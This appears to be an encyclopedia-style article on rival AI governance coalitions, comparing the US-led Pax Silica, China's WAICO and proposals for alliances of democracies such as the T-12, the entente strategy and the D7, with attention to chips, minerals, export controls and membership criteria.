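# Alliances of democracies and China-led bodies in AI governance

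## How AI governance divided into rival groupings

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that governments and companies use to try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is national, but internationally the two countries that lead the technology, the United States and China, have each gathered partners around their own framework. The American grouping is Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition on the supply chains behind AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank. The Chinese grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. In November China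 became the first of them to approve it, and by then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

On these counts, the two memberships together come to about a third of the United Nations' 193 members, and at least one country, Kazakhstan, has joined both. Describing the world as split into two camps therefore overstates the division.

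### Frontier AI, compute and export controls

The contest concerns general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the class changes as developers release new ones. For that reason, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study by Chinese and foreign experts for the World Internet Conference, sets no threshold of size or training compute. Its definition is also broader than most, and includes robots and "agents" (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) built on such models.

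Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, the very large collection of numbers that determines how it responds to an input. Bengio and colleagues report that more training compute still yields more capable models, and that a trained model does better on hard problems in mathematics, software and science when it can use more compute for intermediate steps before answering. A shortage of chips therefore limits which models a country's developers can build, how many people those models can serve, and how much work they can put into each task.

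An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, so the company, or a government with authority over it, can cut a customer off. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, although its owner still needs chips to run it. Chinese developers have released many of the strongest open-weight models, which account for much of China's appeal to other governments.

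Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or models abroad. The United States has aimed them mainly at China, but they have also affected many other countries. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) explained that Biden administration rules sorted countries into three tiers with different access to advanced chips, and that India, Singapore and Malaysia were among those facing caps. When it was published, the Trump administration was reportedly preparing to loosen the system. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce extended the controls to models by ordering Anthropic to restrict two frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to US nationals. It later lifted the order. Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026), in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, conclude that Washington can limit foreign access to leading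 American models whenever it wants. One withdrawn order is weak evidence that it can do so whenever it wants, but it does give foreign governments a reason to keep a second supplier.

### What states bargain over

Chips give the United States its strongest leverage. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the leading AI chips, but only one firm, the Dutch company ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. Everyone else depends on those machines, which ought to give Europe some leverage of its own. But *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, attributes part of Europe's weakness in such bargaining to its lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy.

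China's corresponding leverage is minerals. It has near-monopolies over several critical minerals used in chips and other hardware, and it used them to retaliate in the tariff war that President Trump began in 2025, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The United States has since looked for supplies at home and among its partners. This explains why both powers pay attention to Kazakhstan, a country of about 21 million people with large mineral reserves and cheap electricity. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives an idea of how much investment such a position can attract: a deal of up to $10 billion involving Nvidia for a "data center valley" and, by local officials' count, a record $2.8 billion of direct investment from China in 2025.

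AI models are much harder to stop at a border than shipments of chips or ore. The economist Alicia García-Herrero's central argument in a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Caixin is that policy can fence off hardware supply chains, but a "porous software layer" rules out a clean break between the two sides (García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*). Price also matters. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told a panel covered in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that he expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models over American frontier models "at least on the margin". However, China's government could reverse its policy of openness. Reuters reported in the summer of 2026 that officials in Beijing were considering restrictions on overseas access to some of the country's leading models.

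Rules are the least visible of the four things at stake. A company that sells AI in twenty countries has to satisfy the law in each, and a government that persuades others to copy its rules spares its own companies that expense. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025), how states align with the American, European or Chinese rulebook will affect market access, compliance costs and how easily AI products move across borders. The rulebooks spread through standards bodies, procurement contracts and cloud services, often faster than treaties do. The 35 countries that signed the US-sponsored AI Opportunity Statement in June 2026 committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarized it. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports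 that Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said in 2025 that the organization China was proposing would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

### Coalitions, blocs and conditions of entry

A coalition is a group of states that cooperates on AI under one framework, binding or not. A bloc is a coalition whose members are expected to stay out of a rival one. Journalists often use the words interchangeably, but the difference matters to a country such as Kazakhstan because joining a bloc would keep it from signing with both powers.

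Pax Silica began as a coalition in this sense. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed it, said in January 2026 that he had no interest in a "purity test" over members' dealings with China, and that anyone who applied one "would quickly run out of friends". US officials later took a harder line. In August Reuters described an undated draft letter from the State Department that warned partners against joining rival initiatives: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." By October the State Department was openly telling the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision. If Washington expels or refuses members on that ground, Pax Silica will become a bloc. Many governments don't want that because they are hedging, keeping ties with both powers so as not to depend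 on either. "We don't want this binary choice," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press.

Groupings also differ in whom they admit. A values-gated club admits states based on shared political values such as democracy and human rights, while an open-membership body admits any sovereign state regardless of its political system. WAICO has open membership, at least on paper. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes it as the first intergovernmental body for inclusive AI development that is open to all sovereign states.

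Pax Silica fits neither description well. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories promise technology to "trusted partners" and seek suppliers "committed to fair market practices", but the text does not define trust or contain the terms "democracy" or "human rights". In its 2023 statement of principles, by contrast, China listed democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but insisted that a country's "social system" should have no bearing on its right to develop AI. The wording of a founding text is therefore a poor guide to who may join. The appeal to democracy has lasted longer in corporate marketing. In May 2025, OpenAI offered to help countries build on "democratic AI rails", in coordination with the US government.

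### Chronology

The main steps, from the first shared principles to the founding of WAICO, span about seven years.

- May 2019: The members of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy market democracies, and several other states adopted principles for trustworthy AI that respects human rights and democratic values.
- June 2020: Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI to support research and practical projects in line with those principles.
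- October 2022: The US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.
- October 2023: China set out its principles for governing AI internationally in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which included a call for equal rights to develop and use AI.
- July 2025: The Chinese government proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai, as reported in Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025).
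- December 2025: The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration.
- July 2026: Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

China proposed WAICO almost five months before Pax Silica existed, so the idea cannot have started as a reply to the American initiative, though Pax Silica may well have sped up WAICO's founding. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, follows a common reading in treating WAICO as an apparent response to Pax Silica. The chip controls are a likelier starting point. In its 2023 initiative, a year after the controls began, the Chinese government objected to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt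 the AI supply chain, without naming the United States. Before the split, in June 2019, the G20, with China as a member, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

### Three questions and four positions

It is hard to tell whether such groupings deepen the rivalry between the United States and China, because the chip controls and much of the hostility are older than either grouping. A government may join with others simply to protect its supply of chips, and the rival government may see an attempt to strangle its industry. The American letter gives some support to that suspicion, since Reuters reported that US officials hoped to starve China of resources for the most advanced AI. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that politicizing technology would "stifle global AI advances".

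The groupings offer benefits to their members as well as their leaders. Members of Pax Silica gain access to shared investment opportunities, and Kazakhstan hopes that WAICO will give it a voice in setting standards. The leaders gain minerals, customers and diplomatic support. According to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, China has to court third countries to build a coalition at all, while the United States already has a network of allies. He thinks this gives power to the "swing countries" in between.

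Each grouping could set up arrangements for its own members to coordinate on AI safety, but the United States and China belong to different groupings. AI safety here means preventing serious harm from advanced models, whether through misuse, such as cyberattacks, or through loss of human control. Such harm can spread beyond the country where a developer trained the model, so Qiao and colleagues want governments to make their safety tests comparable, check one another's commitments and share reports of incidents. Little of this is in place even within countries. Of the 24 countries they assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. In July 2026, the US and Chinese governments were still preparing for their first official AI talks under President Trump, as reported in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation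 Organization* (2026).

Four positions recur in this debate. Advocates of an alliance of techno-democracies (democracies with advanced technology sectors) want its members to gain and keep a joint lead in frontier AI, then offer the benefits to countries that cooperate. The Chinese government argues for open membership and for each state's right to choose its own path, and President Xi Jinping told the 2026 conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Skeptics of both say each coalition exists largely to tie other states to its leader's chips, models and rules. A fourth camp says the gravest risks call for safety agreements that include both rivals, even if each also leads its own grouping.

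## The case for a coalition of democracies

Proposals for an alliance of techno-democracies predate the current AI boom. The earliest ones discussed here, from 2020, reflected strong concern about Chinese telecommunications equipment and treated AI as one technology among several. Since 2024, the best-known advocates have come from AI companies, and they see much higher stakes. They believe that whoever leads in the most advanced AI may gain an irreversible military and political advantage.

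### Technology alliances, 2020 to 2022

In October 2020, Jared Cohen, a Google executive, and Richard Fontaine, head of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*. They complained that democracies dealt with technology one country at a time. The United States had banned the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks and threatened to withhold intelligence from allies that bought Huawei's equipment, but many governments resisted because nobody else sold a complete system as cheaply. In the extract CNAS (2020) posted, Cohen and Fontaine wrote that the United States kept an advantage in AI and chip production but had fallen behind China in forming a strategy for using them.

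Cohen and Fontaine proposed a group of twelve countries, the T-12: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. Members needed a top technology sector, an advanced economy and a commitment to liberal democracy. The model was the G7, which grew out of informal talks among finance ministers in 1973, so Cohen and Fontaine wanted no treaty or large secretariat. Members would begin by sharing information about supply chains and the risks of Chinese equipment. They would also agree on standards for uses such as facial recognition, and might lend developing countries money for trusted 5G networks. Later they would jointly restrict exports of chip-making equipment and help move chip production out of China. They could work with China and Russia on matters such as AI safety, within limits. Cohen and Fontaine expected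 both governments to see the group as a threat, but thought continued disunity would do democracies more harm.

CNAS published a more detailed plan the same month with research institutes in Berlin and Tokyo. *Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020) drew on workshops, a survey and interviews involving nearly 200 people. It proposed ten member countries, leaving out Finland, Sweden, India and Israel and adding Italy and the Netherlands, and gave the European Union a seat without a vote. Adding the Netherlands, the home of ASML, made the most practical difference, because Japan, the United States and the Netherlands produced 90% of the world's chip-making equipment. Together, the three could keep most of it from China, which none of them could do alone. To offset the cost to companies that lost Chinese customers, members could jointly fund new chip factories, at $10 billion to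 $20 billion each. They would also keep a shared database of Chinese attempts to acquire foreign technology. Each member would have one vote, and decisions would need consensus.

Rasser and colleagues wrote that the alliance's main purpose was to make its members more competitive, and that it should not exist to "put China down". This is hard to reconcile with the plan's equipment controls, which work only by holding Chinese chipmakers back. Governments adopted the controls without the alliance. The United States restricted equipment exports in October 2022 and has since coordinated informally with other supplier countries.

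The idea reached the US government in 2021 through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up. *A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter in the commission's final report, proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition of American allies and partners. Members would do joint research, share data, align their export controls and investment screening, and help other countries buy digital infrastructure that did not come from China. The chapter also proposed a multilateral AI research institute in the United States. The commission still wanted diplomacy with China, and it paired the coalition with regular high-level talks with Beijing about emerging technology, as VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal in *Toward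 a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022), with more emphasis on joint investment and on countering unfair trade practices.

### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the idea its best-known AI version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he called it an "entente strategy". The strategy concerns "powerful AI", which he defines both there and in his 2026 follow-up, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark says the RAND Corporation also uses the term "entente strategy", and he thinks the strategy harms American security.

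Under the strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use its lead to seek "robust military superiority" and would offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy", as quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would grow isolated, until they too were better off accepting than competing. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He defined the coalition by political system and did not list its members.

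Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more military argument a few months earlier in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His subject is superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than any human. He imagines billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates the result with the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons.

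Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead an alliance of democracies that keeps a "healthy lead" and uses it to enforce safety rules on everyone else. His model for the inner group is something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would receive help with peaceful uses of AI if they accepted limits on dangerous ones, much as the nuclear nonproliferation regime offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo weapons. China would get no access to the leading labs' algorithms or model weights, which Aschenbrenner thought it could easily steal given the labs' security at the time.

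Anthropic made the case again, with figures, in *2028* (May 2026), which describes two scenarios. In one, the US government closes the gaps in its export controls, American models end up 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Chinese companies sell AI to only a few autocracies. In the other, the government does not act, and Chinese models stay a few months behind while winning customers on price. The list of things to withhold is longer than in 2020 and covers chips, chip-making equipment and its maintenance, the use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, and Chinese developers' access to American models. The paper attributes the democracies' advantage in chips to companies in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. But in the scenario Anthropic prefers, every leading AI developer is in the United States, and the allies are left to supply parts and buy the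 product.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the measures safety advocates had pursued so far, including chip controls, were not enough. He proposed a coalition of the United States and its allies that would coordinate its governance of AI risks and its supply chains, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai. At home, governments would require outside testing of the most powerful models and could block those that posed unacceptable risks, according to Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). The coalition would deny adversaries access to its supply chains, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called Cold War logic. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially if they had fewer chips. This is a good reason to look for other evidence for its figures, though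 it doesn't make its argument wrong.

### The argument, step by step

The proposals since 2024 share an argument with five steps:

1. Advanced AI could entrench whoever leads in it.
2. It would be worse for an authoritarian government to hold that position than for democracies to hold it.
3. Democracies jointly control supplies that every developer of frontier AI needs.
4. If they pool those supplies and keep them from their rivals, they can secure a lead.
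5. The lead would let them set common rules and bargain with China from strength.

The claim that authoritarian leadership would be worse is the only mainly moral step in the argument. The claim about control of supplies is factual and anyone can check it today, while the other three steps are predictions.

AI could entrench authoritarian rule through policing or through war. The policing argument is that dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch, arrest and if necessary shoot their subjects, and those people can refuse. Anthropic argues that AI may remove this dependence, and points to the Chinese government's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang as an early case. Aschenbrenner adds that robotic soldiers and police, built to obey, would end the risk of coups and popular revolts. The military argument is weaker because it rests on an analogy with the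 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's military technology was already decades behind, but Aschenbrenner's argument requires AI to create a gap of that size within a few years, and he grants that many frictions could slow this.

If these predictions are wrong and AI spreads more like earlier technologies, the case for a coalition would be roughly what it was in 2020. Democracies would still have reasons to diversify their supply chains and agree on rules for surveillance technology, but much less reason to treat a rival's progress as a threat to their survival.

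Aschenbrenner's version of the moral step is modest. He says he does not know what the right values are, and prefers democracy because it allows people to experiment and correct mistakes. This is easier to accept than a claim that Western values are superior, but it makes the argument depend on the leading country's institutions staying intact. He also writes that "it will be difficult for anyone to resist" using such power to crush dissent. Amodei likewise lists a "rogue corporate actor" alongside dictators among those who might seize power with AI. The entente strategy also assumes that it is fair to make access to AI's benefits depend on political support. If those benefits include new medicines, patients would go without them when their governments refused. Advocates can answer that the nuclear regime also attaches conditions to technology, but those conditions concern weapons, while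 Amodei's require support for a strategy to promote democracy.

The claim about supplies has the best evidence. Besides the 90% share of chip-making equipment that Rasser and colleagues reported in 2020, Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, in which Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. However, advocates disagree about whether chips matter most. Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that the largest AI data centers would run short of electricity before chips, and that China could make very good AI chips with an older manufacturing process. He noted that China had added about as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the United States has in total. If he is right about the largest data centers, democracies control less than they think. So far, though, chips seem to be the tighter limit for China,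 since executives at leading Chinese labs complain of a shortage of compute.

A large advantage in chips has not yet produced a large lead in models. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that, after three and a half years of export controls, the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It attributes the small gap to Chinese engineers' talent and to leaks of American technology. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. American law does not prohibit this because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called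 distillation. A lead of 12 to 24 months therefore depends on governments stopping several kinds of leak at once. The House of Representatives passed a bill on foreign data centers by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it as of May.

Aschenbrenner calls an early safety treaty between equals "fanciful". When two countries are close in AI capability, he argues, each can gain a decisive advantage by breaking the agreement, and each knows that the other can too. A coalition with a clear lead could safely wait, offer terms and enforce them. Anthropic makes a milder claim, that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed while the United States is well ahead. A government with such a lead might still refuse to give up any of it for safety. The nuclear precedent also supports the argument less than Aschenbrenner suggests. The United States negotiated the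 Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 with the Soviet Union rather than imposing it from a position of unchallenged superiority. By then the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as much as Washington did.

### A coalition without Washington

The proposals for the T-12, the NSCAI's coalition and the entente all assume that the United States will be a member and probably the leader. Since 2025, some European and Canadian politicians and scholars have stopped relying on that. *A Strategy For Democratic Survival*, by the historian O'Brien (2025), argued that Washington was moving away from its democratic allies and toward the leading dictatorships, and called for the world's other democracies to work together and constrain the United States. *Can Europe Go It Alone?*, from the Swedish research center SCEEUS, proposed building on the "coalition of the willing",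 the group of governments that formed in 2025 to support Ukraine.

The most detailed plan is the "Democracies-7", or D7, proposed by Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former prime minister of Denmark and secretary general of NATO who now heads the Alliance of Democracies Foundation. He announced it in May 2026 and called it "the new leader of the free world", according to Democracy News Alliance's *Former NATO Secretary General Rasmussen proposes Democracies-7-Group* (2026). Alliance of Democracies' *An Alliance of Middle-Power Democracies Led by a D7* lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which together produce about 30% of the world's economic output.

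The D7 is mainly a plan for trade and security. Its central proposal is an "Economic Article 5", named after NATO's promise of mutual defense. If a country put economic pressure on one member for political ends, the others would buy the member's blocked exports, replace the goods it could no longer get, and restrict imports from the country responsible. This response would require four of the seven votes. Rasmussen's example is a Chinese boycott of New Zealand. He also wants the group to be able to withstand American coercion, so the same procedure could in principle apply to the United States if it cut members off from chips or models for political reasons.

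AI comes under one of six headings, a "Democratic Technology Initiative" that also covers quantum computing and space. Rasmussen wants members to vote together in international standards bodies to keep designs that make surveillance easy from spreading by default. He would revive the kind of joint export controls that Western countries applied to the Soviet bloc. He also suggests an open-source AI coalition in which members would pool research, safety frameworks and compute. He warns that members would be "writing rules for a game the hegemons are winning" if they did not invest jointly.

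This is a thin program for AI, and the D7 could not carry out the entente strategy with it. Its members include South Korea, home to Samsung, and two of the three countries that dominate chip-making equipment, Japan and (through the EU) the Netherlands. But Nvidia is American, the chipmaker TSMC is in Taiwan, and the strongest models come from the United States and China. The D7 could obstruct either power's chip industry, at considerable cost to its own companies, but could not expect to lead in frontier AI. It could gain some protection, because a government that controls something Washington and Beijing both need is harder for either to bully, and seven acting together are harder still.

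Rasmussen concedes that his members have different stakes in China. Japan and South Korea depend heavily on Chinese supply chains, and China is one of the EU's main trading partners. The EU also needs all 27 of its governments to agree on many economic questions. His answer is "variable geometry", in which willing members go ahead on each issue. *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, uses the same phrase and reports that Canada's prime minister Mark Carney, Finland's president Alexander Stubb and the EU have already taken such ideas to India. Flexible membership makes a coalition easier to start, but it suits export controls badly, because if one of two essential suppliers stays out, the buyer goes to that supplier.

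### Who counts as a democracy

Proposals for a coalition of democracies differ on whether to include India. Cohen and Fontaine made it a founding member of the T-12. Rasser and colleagues left it out because Indian officials had told them informally that the country, with its tradition of nonalignment, would probably not want to join at the start. They did not exclude it over doubts about its democracy, and they named it as the logical candidate for later. CEPS reports that India's democracy has since deteriorated considerably under Prime Minister Narendra Modi and that its status is contested, but still places it far from China and Russia, its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies. CEPS also wants India included because of its size. A coalition of rich countries that excludes the world's most populous state will struggle to present its rules as more than the rules of rich countries.

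The founding criteria in *Common Code* are looser than a minimum score on a published democracy index. They require a commitment to liberal democratic values, the rule of law and human rights, together with a large economy, broad technological ability and existing defense ties. The founders would then have to agree unanimously on each new member. This leaves room for judgment, and also for favoritism. Critics can fairly say that such a club selects friends of the United States and calls them democracies. The best reply is that friendship matters too, because members have to trust one another with sensitive technology. In a restatement of the T-12 proposal, CNAS (2021) described the members' long record of trust and cooperation as an advantage that autocracies lack. Researchers at CSET, a center at Georgetown University, were more explicit, assessing American allies for both their AI capability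 and their compatibility as partners.

Webster and Sherman, in *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* (2021), object to all clubs of this kind, arguing that dividing the world into techno-democracies and techno-autocracies, each relying on its own trusted suppliers, ignores how closely people and technologies remain connected. Rasmussen replies to this sort of criticism that the division already exists, since autocracies cooperate openly and put pressure on democracies one at a time. China's boycotts of Australian and Canadian goods support his reply, but it works less well for software and research, where ideas and open-weight models cross borders whatever governments decide.

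Non-democracies also own resources that a coalition needs, such as minerals, energy and capital. Most of the proposals therefore create an outer ring of partners who are not full members. *Common Code* has a mechanism for working with outside countries on particular projects, and the D7 has a tier of "partners" open to non-democratic states that want to cooperate without political alignment. Aschenbrenner is stricter about the most important assets, and insists that a Middle Eastern dictator must not control the core infrastructure for advanced AI, however much money he offers. An outer ring is sensible as long as its members can be replaced. Once a mine or a data center becomes indispensable, its owner can demand the privileges of full membership, and the coalition can no longer enforce its political test. The United States avoided this problem in Pax Silica by not requiring members to be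 democracies.

Backsliding is harder to deal with. Under the consensus rule in *Common Code*, a member that turned authoritarian would keep its veto. An informal group can at least stop inviting a government, as the G8 did with Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. By then, however, Russia had been a member for 16 years, and its democracy had been in decline for much of that time. Rasmussen proposes making core membership of the D7 renewable every two years, after a review of each member's commitment to democracy and willingness to act. That could work if none of the seven members is indispensable.

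Under the entente strategy, allies would struggle to restrain the United States if it became less democratic, because the leading developers and much of the compute are under American jurisdiction. Allies could withhold chip-making equipment, but only after helping Washington gain the lead. Amodei proposes limiting what democratic governments may do with AI at home. According to Fudan University, his June essay calls for restrictions on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and for stronger privacy protections. Congress would have to pass such limits before the lead became decisive, since an American government that already had the power to entrench itself could ignore them.

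## Pax Silica and the coalition the United States has built

Pax Silica includes most of the countries that earlier advocates wanted in an alliance of techno-democracies. Of the twelve governments in Cohen and Fontaine's T-12, all but France and Canada have joined. But the Trump administration chose its partners for what they could add to the AI supply chain, so the coalition also includes Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, none of which is a democracy. Members take on far lighter obligations than the T-12 or *Common Code* would have imposed.

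### The AI Action Plan and the export program

The policy behind the coalition dates from July 2025, when the White House published America's AI Action Plan. The administration proposed to export the full American "stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join what it called America's AI alliance. It reasoned that countries that could not get American AI would turn to rivals. It set no political test for joining, but it wanted partners to adopt export controls that match America's and not to "backfill", meaning sell China what American companies are no longer allowed to. If partners did backfill, Washington could use secondary tariffs or the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

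The plan also sought to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The administration complained that the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and others had produced too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. American diplomats were to argue in those bodies for approaches that favor innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The administration has since objected to global governance more bluntly. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, its delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

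An executive order issued alongside the plan set up the American AI Exports Program. Companies form consortia and offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. The Department of Commerce decides which packages deserve government support. It received 78 applications before it stopped taking them, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and in July 2026 it still had to review them. The State Department runs Pax Silica separately. The coalition did not yet exist when the order was issued in 2025, so the order does not limit sales to its members.

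### Why Washington organized by supply chain

Jacob Helberg's main reason for building the coalition around supply chains is that no country has every part of the chain. He told the Financial Times that chip design technology, chipmaking machines and the ports that ship the chips may all be in different countries, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean's commentary for the think tank ORF America, adds undersea cables, satellites, electricity, water and rare earths to the list.

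This reasoning explains why the coalition includes members that would look odd in an alliance of democracies. The Gulf states have cheap energy and large investment funds, Kazakhstan has minerals, and Panama has the canal. *Common Code* and the D7 would have kept such countries in an outer ring of partners, but the United States let them sign the same declaration as Japan and the United Kingdom.

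Bean describes the design as "hub-and-spoke", with a shared declaration and separate agreements between the United States and each partner. The United States and the UAE, for example, have a bilateral AI Acceleration Partnership, which Helberg singled out in June 2026, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The design lets the United States move quickly, because it can strike a minerals deal with one country and a logistics deal with another without waiting for the rest. The disadvantage for partners is that, without the consensus rule of *Common Code*, each mostly bargains with the United States alone.

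Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the State Department had consistently described Pax Silica as an AI initiative first. When India signed, however, some commentators there took it for a club of chip producers whose members could enforce chokepoints.

### What members commit to

Pax Silica is based on a founding declaration from December 2025. Its members have since produced two more texts, and all three are statements of intent.

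The founding text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), hedges its strongest promises. Signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They "intend" to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices, and they mention overcapacity and dumping, both familiar complaints about China. They also recognize the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government in charge of its own export rules. The text provides for no secretariat, budget, voting or dispute settlement. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement without legal force, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese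 state newspaper Global Times that draws on Euronews.

The second text, the AI Opportunity Statement, dates from the coalition's second summit in Washington in June 2026. Its name varies by source. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the full text as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The UAE Embassy in Washington leaves out "Partnership", as does the State Department announcement quoted in Benzinga's *US, Allies Move To Strengthen AI Supply Chains* (2026), and Axios called the text a declaration.

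Signatories of the Pax Silica Summit joint statement support "pro-innovation" regulation and plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They also want to ease cross-border venture capital and widen access to computing power, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". Governments can sign without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The statement gives Washington broad support for its approach to regulation, but a signatory could keep a strict AI law without breaking any specific promise.

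The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 goes further and has fewer signatories. Its ten original signatories, the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, were also the first ten countries to sign the founding text. They agreed on what they want to protect, and the text now refers to "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists two categories to protect, sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and security and resilience.

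The ten signatories did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding limits on exports to China, 观察者网 noted. This is the largest difference between Pax Silica and the alliance in *Common Code*, which would have coordinated controls on chip-making equipment. The Netherlands, home of ASML, had not signed, but the Financial Times expected it to do so within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. Some EU governments worried that such broad rules could limit their freedom to regulate technology.

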